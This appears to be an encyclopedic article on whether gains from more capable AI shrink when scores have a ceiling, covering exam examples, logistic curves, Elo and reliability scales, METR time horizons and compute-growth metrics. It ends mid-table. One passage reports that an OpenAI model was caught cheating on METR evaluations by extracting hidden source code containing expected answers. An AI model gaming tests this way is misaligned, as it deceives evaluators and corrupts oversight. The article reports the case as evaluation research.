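# Diminishing returns to intelligence when performance has a ceiling

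## The question and its terms

Diminishing returns to intelligence is the idea that each gain in a system's ability improves its results less than the previous gain did. It comes up mostly in arguments about how much an artificial intelligence far more able than any human could do with its advantage. The idea is easiest to state for tasks with a maximum score. A system that answers 90% of an exam correctly can improve by at most ten percentage points, however able it becomes.

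Most of the terms come from the exam example. *Capability* is how able the system is, measured on a chosen scale. The *score* is the exam result, here 90%. The *maximum* is the highest possible score, 100%, and a score that has a maximum is a *bounded score*. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) use the same example in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, a paper about AI agents that revise their own code. On an exam marked out of a hundred, a student can never gain more than the marks not yet earned. They infer that each further hour of study returns less than the last. That doesn't strictly follow, because the maximum limits the sum of all future gains but not their order, so a student may gain nothing from one hour and five marks from the next.

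The *ceiling* is the best score any system could get with the information and actions the task allows, and it may be lower than the maximum. Suppose misprints in four of the exam's hundred questions leave each with two equally defensible answers. The marking key accepts only one, and candidates can't tell which. A perfect candidate gets the other 96 right and guesses correctly on about two of the four, so the ceiling is 98% on average, while the maximum is still 100%. *Headroom* is the distance between the current best score and the ceiling. If the best score so far is 90%, the headroom is eight points, not ten. If the rules changed to let candidates ask the examiner questions, the ceiling would return to 100% even though nobody's ability had changed.

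The maximum score on a scale is usually not the task's ceiling. The maximum is a convention that everyone knows before the exam starts, whereas the ceiling depends on the task itself and may take a great deal of work to find. Some scores have a ceiling but no maximum. For example, no rule limits the profit a trader can report, but only so much profit can be made in a market on a given day.

The limit of a particular AI system is different from the ceiling of a task. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that a coding agent has a best attainable quality as long as its *weights*, the numbers that training sets inside a model, stay fixed. That limit applies only to that trained model. It may be below the top of their quality scale, and retraining could raise it. A task's ceiling applies to every system that attempts the task under the same rules, so the fact that one model has stopped improving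 is weak evidence that it has reached the task's ceiling.

The last term, *marginal return*, means the extra score or value that comes from one more unit of capability. If one unit takes the system from 90% to 94% and the next takes it from 94% to 96%, the marginal return has fallen from four points to two. Exam marks are easy to count, but there is no agreed way to count units of capability. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this problem would remain even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence. A ranking does not fix how far apart the systems are, and marginal returns depend on those distances.

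### Resources, capability, score and value

The phrase "diminishing returns to intelligence" runs together three questions:

- How much capability do extra resources buy, such as computing power, data or researchers' time?
- How much score does extra capability buy?
- How much value does extra score buy?

The answers can differ for the same system, with poor returns at one link in the chain and good returns at another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) accepts that as developers spend more on training large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, test loss (the models' prediction error on text kept out of training) falls by less and less. The paper argues that this may not settle whether the spending is worthwhile, because a model's economic value may lie in finishing long jobs with many steps, and a small improvement on each step can make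 a much longer job feasible.

An experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues shows how these links can be confused in practice. They gave a coding agent four rounds to repair each of 55 real software faults, and ran it with two models of different strength. Their measure of improvement per round fell from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 with one model, and from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 with the other. The number of attempts, which is a resource, grew from round to round while the underlying model stayed equally able, so the decline is not evidence of diminishing returns to intelligence, though it looks like it. The stronger model did better mainly because it solved more of the tasks on the first try, and the round-by-round decline does not show this difference in capability. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues add that the tasks left for later rounds were fewer and harder, which would slow improvement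 anyway.

Gains in score can just as easily differ from gains in value. A candidate who needs 95% to get a licence gains nothing by improving from 90% to 94%, but one more point may make a career possible.

The argument from ceilings is about how much capability raises the score and how much the score is worth. It has no implications for how much capability costs. Capability could become cheaper every year while a laboratory's exam results barely change, or become more expensive while each extra point brings in more money than the last.

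### Where the dispute arose

The modern argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind", and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. He also forecast that someone would, more probably than not, build one within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*), but nobody did.

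Good goes from one better machine to an explosion in a single sentence. As Ord observes, this step depends on each machine building another that is better than itself at building machines. Good doesn't explain why the improvements should stay large. If each improvement is much smaller than the last, the machines may never become much better than the first.

Later sceptics focused on this gap. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, identifies the assumption that intelligence can improve itself "without rapidly diminishing returns" and uses a simulation to test how much intelligence speeds up discovery. An agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses, and every test takes the same time whichever agent runs it. Intelligence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing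 at random. Raising intelligence from 0.0009 to 0.9 let the agent complete all its discoveries up to 82 times faster, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 made the agent at most 1.12 times faster.

So the same simulated world gave enormous returns to intelligence at the bottom of the range and almost none at the top. Some of that flattening comes from how Luuk set up the scale. Intelligence cannot exceed 1, and 1 already means choosing the best available hypothesis every time. The model leaves out agents clever enough to devise quicker tests or to work out an answer without testing. Luuk restricts it this way because he thinks experiments in the physical world take time that no amount of thinking can remove. A reader who rejects that premise need not accept the flattening.

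In the 2020s the dispute also spread through internet forums on AI risk, where it widened from self-improvement to the effects of intelligence on the world. Contributors argued over betting, planning, chess and the careers of very clever people, often without first settling which of the three questions they were answering.

AI forecasters care because the speed of progress and its consequences depend on the answers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the AI research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. The paper lists diminishing returns among the frictions that the loop might overcome, based on evidence it describes as preliminary and sometimes mixed. The loop is no longer wholly hypothetical. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude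 had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase as of May 2026.

How fast such a loop runs depends largely on how much capability each round of research adds. Forecasting what the resulting systems could do is a separate problem, and performance ceilings matter directly to it. Two forecasters might agree that machines will pass human ability within a few years but expect very different things afterwards, because one thinks the best human strategists and scientists are already close to what their fields allow and the other thinks they are far from it. Ord makes the related point that the loop itself might stall well short of the limits of intelligence. Writers sometimes assume, without saying so, that an intelligence explosion would stop only at those limits, and then reason as if its product were perfectly rational or knew everything.

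### Three claims about shrinking returns

**Returns shrink because tasks are bounded.** On this view, performance at most tasks cannot pass some limit, so beyond a certain point extra ability improves it little. The limit may come from the scoring rule, as with an exam, or from the world, as with the chaotic systems discussed in AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. Most predictions about the future of such a system are impossible to make reliably, and a planner who cannot predict better cannot use predictions to plan better. AI Impacts claims that intelligence becomes much less useful there, though not useless, since the statistics of chaotic motion are sometimes predictable even when the particular outcome is not.

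**The limits of a domain are unknown in advance and may lie far above human level.** People who hold this view usually accept that a ceiling exists somewhere, but they think no one can tell where it is before reaching it. They consider human performance a poor guide because human brains evolved under tight constraints of size and energy that machines do not share. The view is compatible with Ord's treatment of growth, in which progress can cover many orders of magnitude before it plateaus, and the plateau may hardly show until then. Strictly, though, the view claims only that the limits are unknown, which supports a confident forecast of vast headroom no more than a confident forecast of none.

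**On one view, returns appear to shrink partly because of the choice of scale.** Raising an exam score from 90% to 99% adds only nine points, but it cuts the number of mistakes by a factor of ten. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests made up of short tasks "may give an illusion of slowing progress" for a similar reason. Ord notes that the same progress can show increasing returns on one reasonable measure and diminishing returns on another, with little agreement about which measure is the natural one, or whether any is. That doubt applies equally to measures that make progress look better.

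A person could accept all three claims at once. They conflict only over particular tasks, where much of the conflict depends on the difference between the maximum and the ceiling. On an exam without misprints, someone who counts tenfold cuts in mistakes can keep counting them indefinitely as the score rises from 99% to 99.9% and beyond. On the misprinted exam, no system can average fewer than two mistakes in a hundred, so improvement stops there on either scale.

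## Why gains shrink when a score has a maximum

The argument from a maximum score has two premises and two conclusions:

1. The score has a maximum.
2. More capability never lowers the score.
3. So all the gains together can't exceed the distance from the starting score to the maximum.
4. So if capability keeps growing step after step, the gain per step tends to zero.

"Tends to zero" means that however small an amount you choose, such as a hundredth of a point, every gain from some step onwards is smaller than that.

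The proof uses the monotone convergence theorem. If a sequence of numbers never falls and never exceeds some bound, the numbers approach a limit, which is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. Suppose the scores approach 96%. Since 96% is the smallest number that no score exceeds, some system must score above 95.99%. Every later system scores at least as much as that one and at most 96%, so all later gains together add up to less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The same reasoning applies to any margin, however small.

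A system that scores 90% can gain a whole point at most ten more times, or a tenth of a point at most a hundred more times. Endless gains of any fixed size would carry it past 100%, so its gains must eventually shrink if it keeps improving.

The argument fails if extra capability can lower the score, because results could then swing between 60% and 70% forever and the changes would never shrink toward zero. Real systems do sometimes get worse. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues mention SEAL, a method in which a language model writes data for its own further training. The model's performance on earlier tasks declined as the updates accumulated. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old versions and counting only the best score so far, which never falls.

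### Two uses of the theorem

*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) applies the theorem to AI models in general. It considers a fixed collection of tasks, each with some probability of being drawn, and an endless series of ever larger systems. A system's score is the probability that it can solve a randomly drawn task. Majumdar assumes that each system can still solve everything its predecessor could, so the gain at each step is the probability of drawing a task that the new system can solve and the old one couldn't. Each task can become newly solvable only once, so the gains add up to at most 1 and therefore tend to zero.

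The proof uses no facts about neural networks, so it would apply equally to a series of encyclopaedias, each thicker than the last. It holds only if the tasks stay fixed. When developers replace a benchmark with a harder one, scores drop and large gains become possible again. Majumdar leaves the case of changing tasks to later work.

Majumdar also gives a numerical bound for prediction tasks. It applies to a predictor that combines every hypothesis whose shortest description is at most *n* bits long, halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit. Going from *n* to *n* + 1 bits changes the predictor's average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most twice the total weight of the hypotheses longer than *n* bits. That weight shrinks to zero as *n* grows, but the gains can still rise and fall beneath the bound. The bound also doesn't give a usable forecast for a real model, because no program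 can compute the shortest description of an arbitrary hypothesis.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a coding agent that revises its own drafts. They score each draft's quality from 0 to 1 and assume that each round has a positive minimum gain in expected quality. These minimum gains can't add up to more than the gap between the first draft's quality and 1, so they tend to zero. They checked the algebra with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but note that Lean can't check whether real agents meet the assumptions.

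Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also prove a converse: if every round adds at least some fixed amount, quality eventually passes any level. They connect this case with agents that rewrite their own tools and so keep increasing the range of changes they can make. On a scale that stops at 1, though, no agent can keep gaining at least a fixed amount every round. Better tools might let an agent reach 0.9 instead of 0.7, but its gains would still tend to zero. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that their result about diminishing returns depends on quality having a fixed maximum, which someone with an open-ended goal would deny.

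The experiments give the theorem less support than the paper suggests. The paper describes the falling gains over four rounds of repairs as the shape the theorem predicts. But the theorem makes no prediction about any three consecutive gains, and the same three in reverse order would also have fitted under the maximum.

In 401 work sessions with AI help, the number of lines of code that programmers added or deleted fell to about 77% of its previous size from one saved change to the next. In 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools, it fell to 86%. There is no maximum number of lines that a programmer can change, so a maximum can't explain either decline. Programmers may just make the big changes first and polish afterwards.

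### Gains can rise before they fall

Gains that approach zero don't have to shrink at every step. The table shows a score that follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Each row adds one unit of capability.

| Units of capability added | Score | Gain from the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | – |
| 1 | 5% | 3 points |
| 2 | 12% | 7 points |
| 3 | 27% | 15 points |
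| 4 | 50% | 23 points |
| 5 | 73% | 23 points |
| 6 | 88% | 15 points |
| 7 | 95% | 7 points |
| 8 | 98% | 3 points |

The table uses the formula score = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the system's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *C* − *D* runs from −4 to 4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a curve of this type, with an adjustable slope, to place many AI benchmarks on one scale of capability. According to the paper, benchmark scores roughly follow an S-shape as computing power grows and as time passes. The paper describes its use of a single number as a simplification that can't really capture what a model is able to do.

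A test produces an S-shaped curve when most of its questions are of medium difficulty. Each added unit of capability lets the test-taker answer slightly harder questions, and the score rises by the share of questions at that level of difficulty. Few questions are very easy or very hard, so the gains are small at both ends. If most of the questions were hard, the gains would keep growing until the score was close to its maximum.

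On a logistic curve, the gain in score from a very small increase in capability is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the score as a fraction. This product is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. We can therefore expect each equal increase in capability to add less than the one before if we know that the score follows a logistic curve and has passed 50%, but not if we know only that it has a maximum.

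A contributor to an internet forum made a similar point with rounder numbers. Gains fall across accuracies of 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%, but rise across 6.25%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%. The contributor treated every step in both series as one bit of improvement. The steps are not quite equivalent, because each step in the rising series doubles the success rate, while each step in the falling series halves the error rate. The point still holds, since gains on a logistic curve also rise below 50% and fall above it.

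This bears on the exam illustration that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues use, in which every hour of study returns less than the last. If each unit in the table were an hour of study, the first hour would bring three points and the fourth would bring 23. They are more careful in their appendix, where they note that the theorem limits the total improvement but not how it is spread over the rounds, and add, "No rate is claimed here". Elsewhere they call gains that merely tend to zero "strict diminishing returns", which makes it easy to assume that each gain is smaller than the last.

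Studies of people learning give some support both to gains that shrink from the start and to gains that grow until the score reaches its maximum. *Initial development of skill with a reversed bicycle* followed people learning to ride a bicycle that steers the opposite way from a normal one. They improved slowly from day to day at first, and some then improved quickly. The researchers fitted a curve on which each day's gain is larger than the last until the curve reaches 20 metres and goes flat. It fit better than a curve whose gains shrink from the start, with a typical error of 1.30 metres against 2.25 metres.

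Steadily shrinking gains are the more familiar finding in psychology, but some of the smoothness may come from averaging across learners. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 individual learning curves, each with 500 measurements, from four cognitive tasks. A series of curves joined end to end, each with shrinking gains, described individual learners better than a single such curve. At the joins, performance typically dipped briefly and then rose above its earlier level. An hour of study that leads a student to a better method may well improve performance more than the hour before it, even if the average gain for a class shrinks smoothly.

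### Speed, ceiling and unit

The theorem also puts no limit on how slowly the gains fade. Take two systems that start at 0% and gain 50 points from their first step. One halves its remaining shortfall at every step and is within a tenth of a point of 100% after ten steps. The other has a shortfall of 100/(*n* + 1) points after *n* steps, so it is still nine points short after ten steps and needs 999 steps to come within a tenth of a point. Both systems' gains shrink at every step. There is no slowest case, because for any series that approaches a total, another approaches its total more slowly. The theorem also allows a score to stay at 2% for a thousand steps and then climb to 98% in the next five.

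The theorem also doesn't locate the ceiling. The scores have a limit somewhere between the current score and the maximum, and that limit may lie below the ceiling if all the systems in the series share some defect. Majumdar's further result, about logic, doesn't locate the ceiling either. By a theorem of the logician J. Barkley Rosser, any consistent reasoning system that includes enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, has some statement that it can neither prove nor refute. Every system in Majumdar's series therefore has at least one unsolved task. But such a task may almost never come up, and a later system with more axioms may settle it, so the scores could still approach 100%. Estimating from data where a curve will level off is a separate problem.

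The theorem applies to steps of any size, so it is very general but doesn't define a fair unit of capability. In Majumdar's series, a step stands loosely for more data, more computing power, a larger model or better algorithms, and the steps need not be equal. Suppose a laboratory's first new model moves one unit along the table, from 50% to 73%, and its next moves three units, from 73% to 98%. The gain rises from 23 points to 25, although the score is well past the midpoint.

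The argument also requires an unlimited number of steps in capability. If capability has a maximum, as it does on Luuk's scale from 0 to 1, the last step could produce the largest gain.

### Diminishing is not the same as bounded

A score with a maximum can have gains that rise for a long time. Gains that shrink at every step can also add up to an unlimited total. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never passes 2, but the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, eventually passes any number. In the harmonic series, 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than a half, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on, with each group twice as long as the last. Since there is always another group, the total grows without limit.

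Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. One of his reasons was diminishing returns. He argued that AI systems are often easy to improve at first but then become very hard to improve. If a system's first improvement adds half its original intelligence, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before, the system can improve itself infinitely many times without exceeding double its original intelligence.

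Walsh is right that the total gain is finite if each improvement is half the size of the one before. That total is always twice the first improvement, so the system approaches double its starting intelligence only if the first improvement adds half the starting level. If the first improvement makes the system ten times as intelligent, later ones take it towards 19 times its starting level, so a bound of this kind would still allow a very large change.

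The halving is also an assumption. Walsh supports the general idea of falling returns with the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Allen argued that understanding a natural system more deeply takes more and more specialised knowledge, so each advance is harder than the last. That is a reason to expect smaller improvements, but it doesn't show that their total is finite.

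Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that improvements can get smaller every time while intelligence still grows without limit, as the sum of the harmonic series does. He added that returns might not diminish at all, because a better system might make better discoveries about how to improve itself. He judged this "just as possible" as the alternative but gave no evidence that the two were equally likely. In earlier work he had expected easy improvements to run out and valuable changes to form a bell curve. Gains with that shape would add up to an S-shaped total that levels off, much like the one in the table.

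His example shows that shrinking improvements don't imply a bounded total. It gives much less support to the idea of runaway growth, which Walsh was mainly arguing against, because the harmonic series grows extremely slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10. Whether that is slow in practice depends on how long a generation lasts. That many generations would take longer than recorded history at one a year, but less than nine days at one a minute.

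The reply doesn't answer the argument about exam scores. Improvements in intelligence might follow a harmonic series, since nobody has shown that intelligence has a maximum, but gains on a test marked out of 100 can't follow one forever, because their total would eventually exceed 100.

Walsh noted that whether growth in intelligence looks exponential depends on the scale, because exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The scale also matters in his own example, where intelligence rises from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. Each improvement is half the previous one if we measure intelligence directly, but if we count how many times the gap to 2 has halved, progress is one unit per generation indefinitely.

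## One ability measured on several scales

Suppose four systems attempt the same kind of short task, such as adding two numbers, and succeed 90%, 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% of the time. Each makes about a tenth as many mistakes as the one before. The table shows their performance in percentage points, nines of reliability (the number of tenfold cuts in the error rate) and Elo points (the rating scale of competitive chess), and by the length of job they can finish.

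| Success rate | Points gained | Nines | Elo lead over an opponent beaten at this rate | Independent steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 1 | 382 | 7 |
| 99% | 9 | 2 | 798 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 3 | 1,200 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 4 | 1,600 | 6,931 |

Measured in points, each improvement is a tenth the size of the last. The improvements are all the same size in nines and nearly the same size in Elo points. In steps, each is about ten times the size of the last. Two people could therefore agree on every result but disagree about whether returns are diminishing, because one is reading the second column and the other the fifth.

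### How to calculate the columns

The values in the points column are calculated by subtraction. The number of nines is −log₁₀ *e*, where *e* is the error rate, so an error rate of 1%, or 10⁻², gives two nines. The number can be fractional, so a success rate of 95% is 1.3 nines.

The Elo column comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength γ. Player *i* beats player *j* with probability γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a lottery in which each player holds as many tickets as their strength and the winner is whoever holds the one ticket picked. A player with 90 tickets against 10 wins 90% of the time, at odds of nine to one. An Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀ γ plus a constant, so one player's lead over another is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Odds of 9 give a lead of 382 points, and odds of 99,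 a 99% win rate, give 798. Each further nine in the win rate, as in 99.9%, multiplies the odds by just over ten and adds about 400 points. The calculation assumes a game without draws.

Ord treats strength as the more fundamental quantity and Elo as its logarithm. The four systems in the table have 9, 99, 999 and 9,999 times the strength of their opponents, so each gain in strength is ten times the last. People can therefore describe the same history of chess programs as linear or exponential progress.

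For the last column, imagine a job of *n* steps in which a single mistake ruins the result. If each step fails with probability *e*, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a required success rate *q* and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln *q* / ln(1 − *e*).

With *q* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.01, *n* is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69. For small error rates, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so *n* is about 0.693 / *e*. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows a job about ten times as long.

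Requiring a higher success rate shortens the jobs each system can finish but barely changes this tenfold growth. The system with 99.9% accuracy per step can finish 693 steps half the time, but only about ten steps if it has to succeed 99% of the time. Small gains in accuracy also add far more steps near the top of the scale. At a 50% success rate, an extra tenth of a percentage point adds less than a tenth of a step at 90% accuracy, about eight steps at 99%, and nearly 350 steps at 99.8%.

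None of these conversions creates more room for improvement. On the misprinted exam, where the ceiling is 98%, no candidate can average better than 1.7 nines or have an even chance of answering more than about 34 questions in a row correctly. The values in the last three columns of the table can keep growing only while the error rate can keep falling.

### Long jobs in practice

Sinha and colleagues use the step formula to explain how models could improve quickly at long jobs while their scores on short tests barely change. Suppose the longest job a model can finish half the time keeps doubling, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Its accuracy per step must rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. The first doubling requires a gain of 21 points, and the last requires a gain of about one.

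To see how real models behave, the researchers designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, it got a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. It had to give the new total without writing out any working. The researchers tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (weights) and three Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, using 100 sequences of words.

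All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to get to that point. The models struggled with combining the operations, since they were nearly perfect at looking up numbers or adding them alone.

Larger models kept the total correct for more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to diminish. The models scored almost the same on the first turn but diverged on later ones, which is the paper's main evidence that short tests can hide progress. But Sinha and colleagues tested only one artificial task and had at most four sizes in a family, too few to fit a scaling law.

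Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, which the step formula doesn't account for. The growing length of the conversation might have caused this, or the models might have done worse after seeing their own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when the history contained no errors, so length caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history increased.

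They call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. Over 100 turns, length alone did almost no harm to models with more than 200 billion parameters, but these models still did worse after errors.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. The record also left out the reasoning from earlier turns, so those turns may have had less influence on each new answer. Deleting older turns helped the models that didn't reason, which fits the second explanation, but deletion works only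 on tasks that require just the latest total. Telling models to recheck their earlier answers gave mixed results and filled their context windows sooner.

A separate test measured how many numbers a model could add in one go with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out their working, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. Among the leading reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, the results for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet would correspond to accuracies per step of about 99.99% and 99.95%, so a difference of about 0.04 percentage points would produce a fivefold difference in how many numbers they could add.

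The last column of the table applies only to jobs in which errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to repair. If a model's error rate starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with every step, its chance of a perfect run drops below one half at the 29th step, compared with the 69th at a constant 1%. If a model errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it has an even chance of finishing about 693 steps. Single-step accuracy measured at the start can therefore overestimate or underestimate how long a job the model can finish.

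Self-conditioning probably also occurs in tasks other than adding numbers. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three more realistic tests of AI agents, and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They warn that deciding whether a step was correct in those tasks is partly subjective.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, which uses human working time instead of steps. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR runs each model on more than a hundred software tasks of different lengths and fits a logistic curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The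 horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. An 80% horizon is calculated the same way and is shorter.

We can check the step formula by comparing the two horizons. If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of failure, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, since ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 = 3.1. Fogelson and colleagues report a ratio of 5 in METR's fitted curve, so success declines more gradually with task length than the formula implies. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so a model may fail at a hard ten-minute task and finish an easy two-hour one.

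In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. By the new estimates, the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March METR lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

Since then, METR has had difficulty measuring the longest time horizons. Its longest tasks take a person about 16 hours, and it considers estimates beyond that unreliable. In May it could say only that the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. A time horizon has no maximum, but when a model can do nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to fit the curve well.

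Cheating can also make a model's horizon harder to estimate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

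In September, METR (2026) tested the capability of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. In November, the organisation published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

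In the same month, Naam objected in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon overstates what models can do at work, because tests that a computer can mark favour clear-cut tasks and real research is messier. He points to internal OpenAI data, in which the length of task that models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. He is objecting more to the choice of tasks than to the use of time as a scale. A horizon measured on messy tasks would still be a length of time and could still double at regular intervals, from a lower starting point or at a slower pace.

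### Meek and mighty metrics

The choice of scale matters when Fogelson and colleagues ask whether AI developers with small budgets will catch up with those that spend ever more. They imagine one developer whose spending on training grows exponentially and another whose spending stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for these improvements, grows exponentially for both, but faster for the developer whose spending grows.

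They consider measures of performance that change smoothly with compute and never fall as compute grows. They call such a measure *meek* if the gap between the two developers shrinks to zero over time, whatever their starting point and growth rates. In symbols, *P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀) tends to zero as time *t* grows, for all growth factors *b* > *a* > 1 and every initial amount of compute *C*₀. All other such measures are *mighty*. The gap on a mighty measure need not widen and can instead stay constant at a value above zero.

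Every bounded measure is meek. The proof applies the monotone convergence theorem again, this time to two developers. Both have compute that grows without limit, so their scores approach the same limit and the gap between them shrinks toward zero.

Unbounded measures can be of either type, and the boundary between the types is log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Suppose two developers each start with one unit of compute, and one's compute grows a hundredfold each year while the other's grows tenfold. After *t* years, the base-10 logarithms of their compute are 2*t* and *t*.

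- On the measure log *C*, the gap is *t*, which grows forever.
- On log log *C*, the gap is log 2*t* − log *t*, which is always log 2, or 0.3.
- On log log log *C*, the gap shrinks to zero, although the measure itself has no upper limit.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that an unbounded measure is meek exactly when it grows more slowly than log log *C*, meaning that its ratio to log log *C* tends to zero. The proof requires that, from some point on, the measure's slope against log log *C* either only rises or only falls. They also show that the same measures are meek if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, though the gap takes longer to close.

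Very few unbounded measures in practical use grow that slowly. For log₁₀ log₁₀ *C* to rise from 1 to 2, compute has to grow from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ units, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In practice, then, the classification depends mostly on whether a measure has a bound.

Many bounded measures of ability have an unbounded counterpart. A player's win rate against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100%, but its Bradley–Terry strength may keep rising. As the error rate per step falls towards zero, the number of steps a model can complete without error half the time grows without limit. Test accuracy can be restated as nines of reliability (99% is two nines, 99.9% is three), which keep increasing as long as more compute keeps reducing errors.

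Fogelson and colleagues derive the link between accuracy and nines from scaling laws, which describe how the prediction error of language models falls as developers add compute. The part of the error that training can remove, *L*, falls as a power of compute, *C*, according to *L* = *AC*^−α, where *A* and α are constants. The chance of producing one correct token (a word or piece of a word) is about *e*^−*L*, where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. An answer that needs *T* correct tokens in a row is correct with probability *e*^−*LT*, so when the error rate is small, it is about *LT*. Halving the error rate therefore requires halving *L*, which takes about 90 times the training compute with the constants of a widely used scaling law.

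By the same arithmetic, if the law holds over such a range, each new row of this section's first table would take about three million times as much compute as the row before. Returns to spending can therefore be extremely poor even when each row adds the same number of nines.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of scaling law. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* uses an older law in which the whole prediction error, including any part that training can't remove, is inversely proportional to the 1/20th power of compute. Halving the error therefore takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. The paper also defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the error, so halving the error doubles the accuracy, and the same curve appears as unlimited growth instead of a slow approach to a floor.

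METR's results fit neither number well. The growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues use for chips, algorithms and spending imply that leading developers' effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. If halving the error rate takes 90 times as much compute, the error rate would halve about every 22 months, and by the step formula the time horizon would double in the same period. In the METR trend they use, the time horizon doubles every seven months. Better training after the initial stage and models' ability to correct their own mistakes may each explain part of the difference.

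They also use METR's trend to show how the two kinds of measure can give opposite impressions of the same progress. Both developers start level with GPT-4 in March 2023. The leading developer's 50% horizon doubles every seven months, and the developer with a fixed budget follows the same path at about 55% of the speed. Their published constants give these values:

| March of | Leading developer's horizon | Fixed-budget developer's horizon | Leading developer's success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget developer's success on one-hour tasks |
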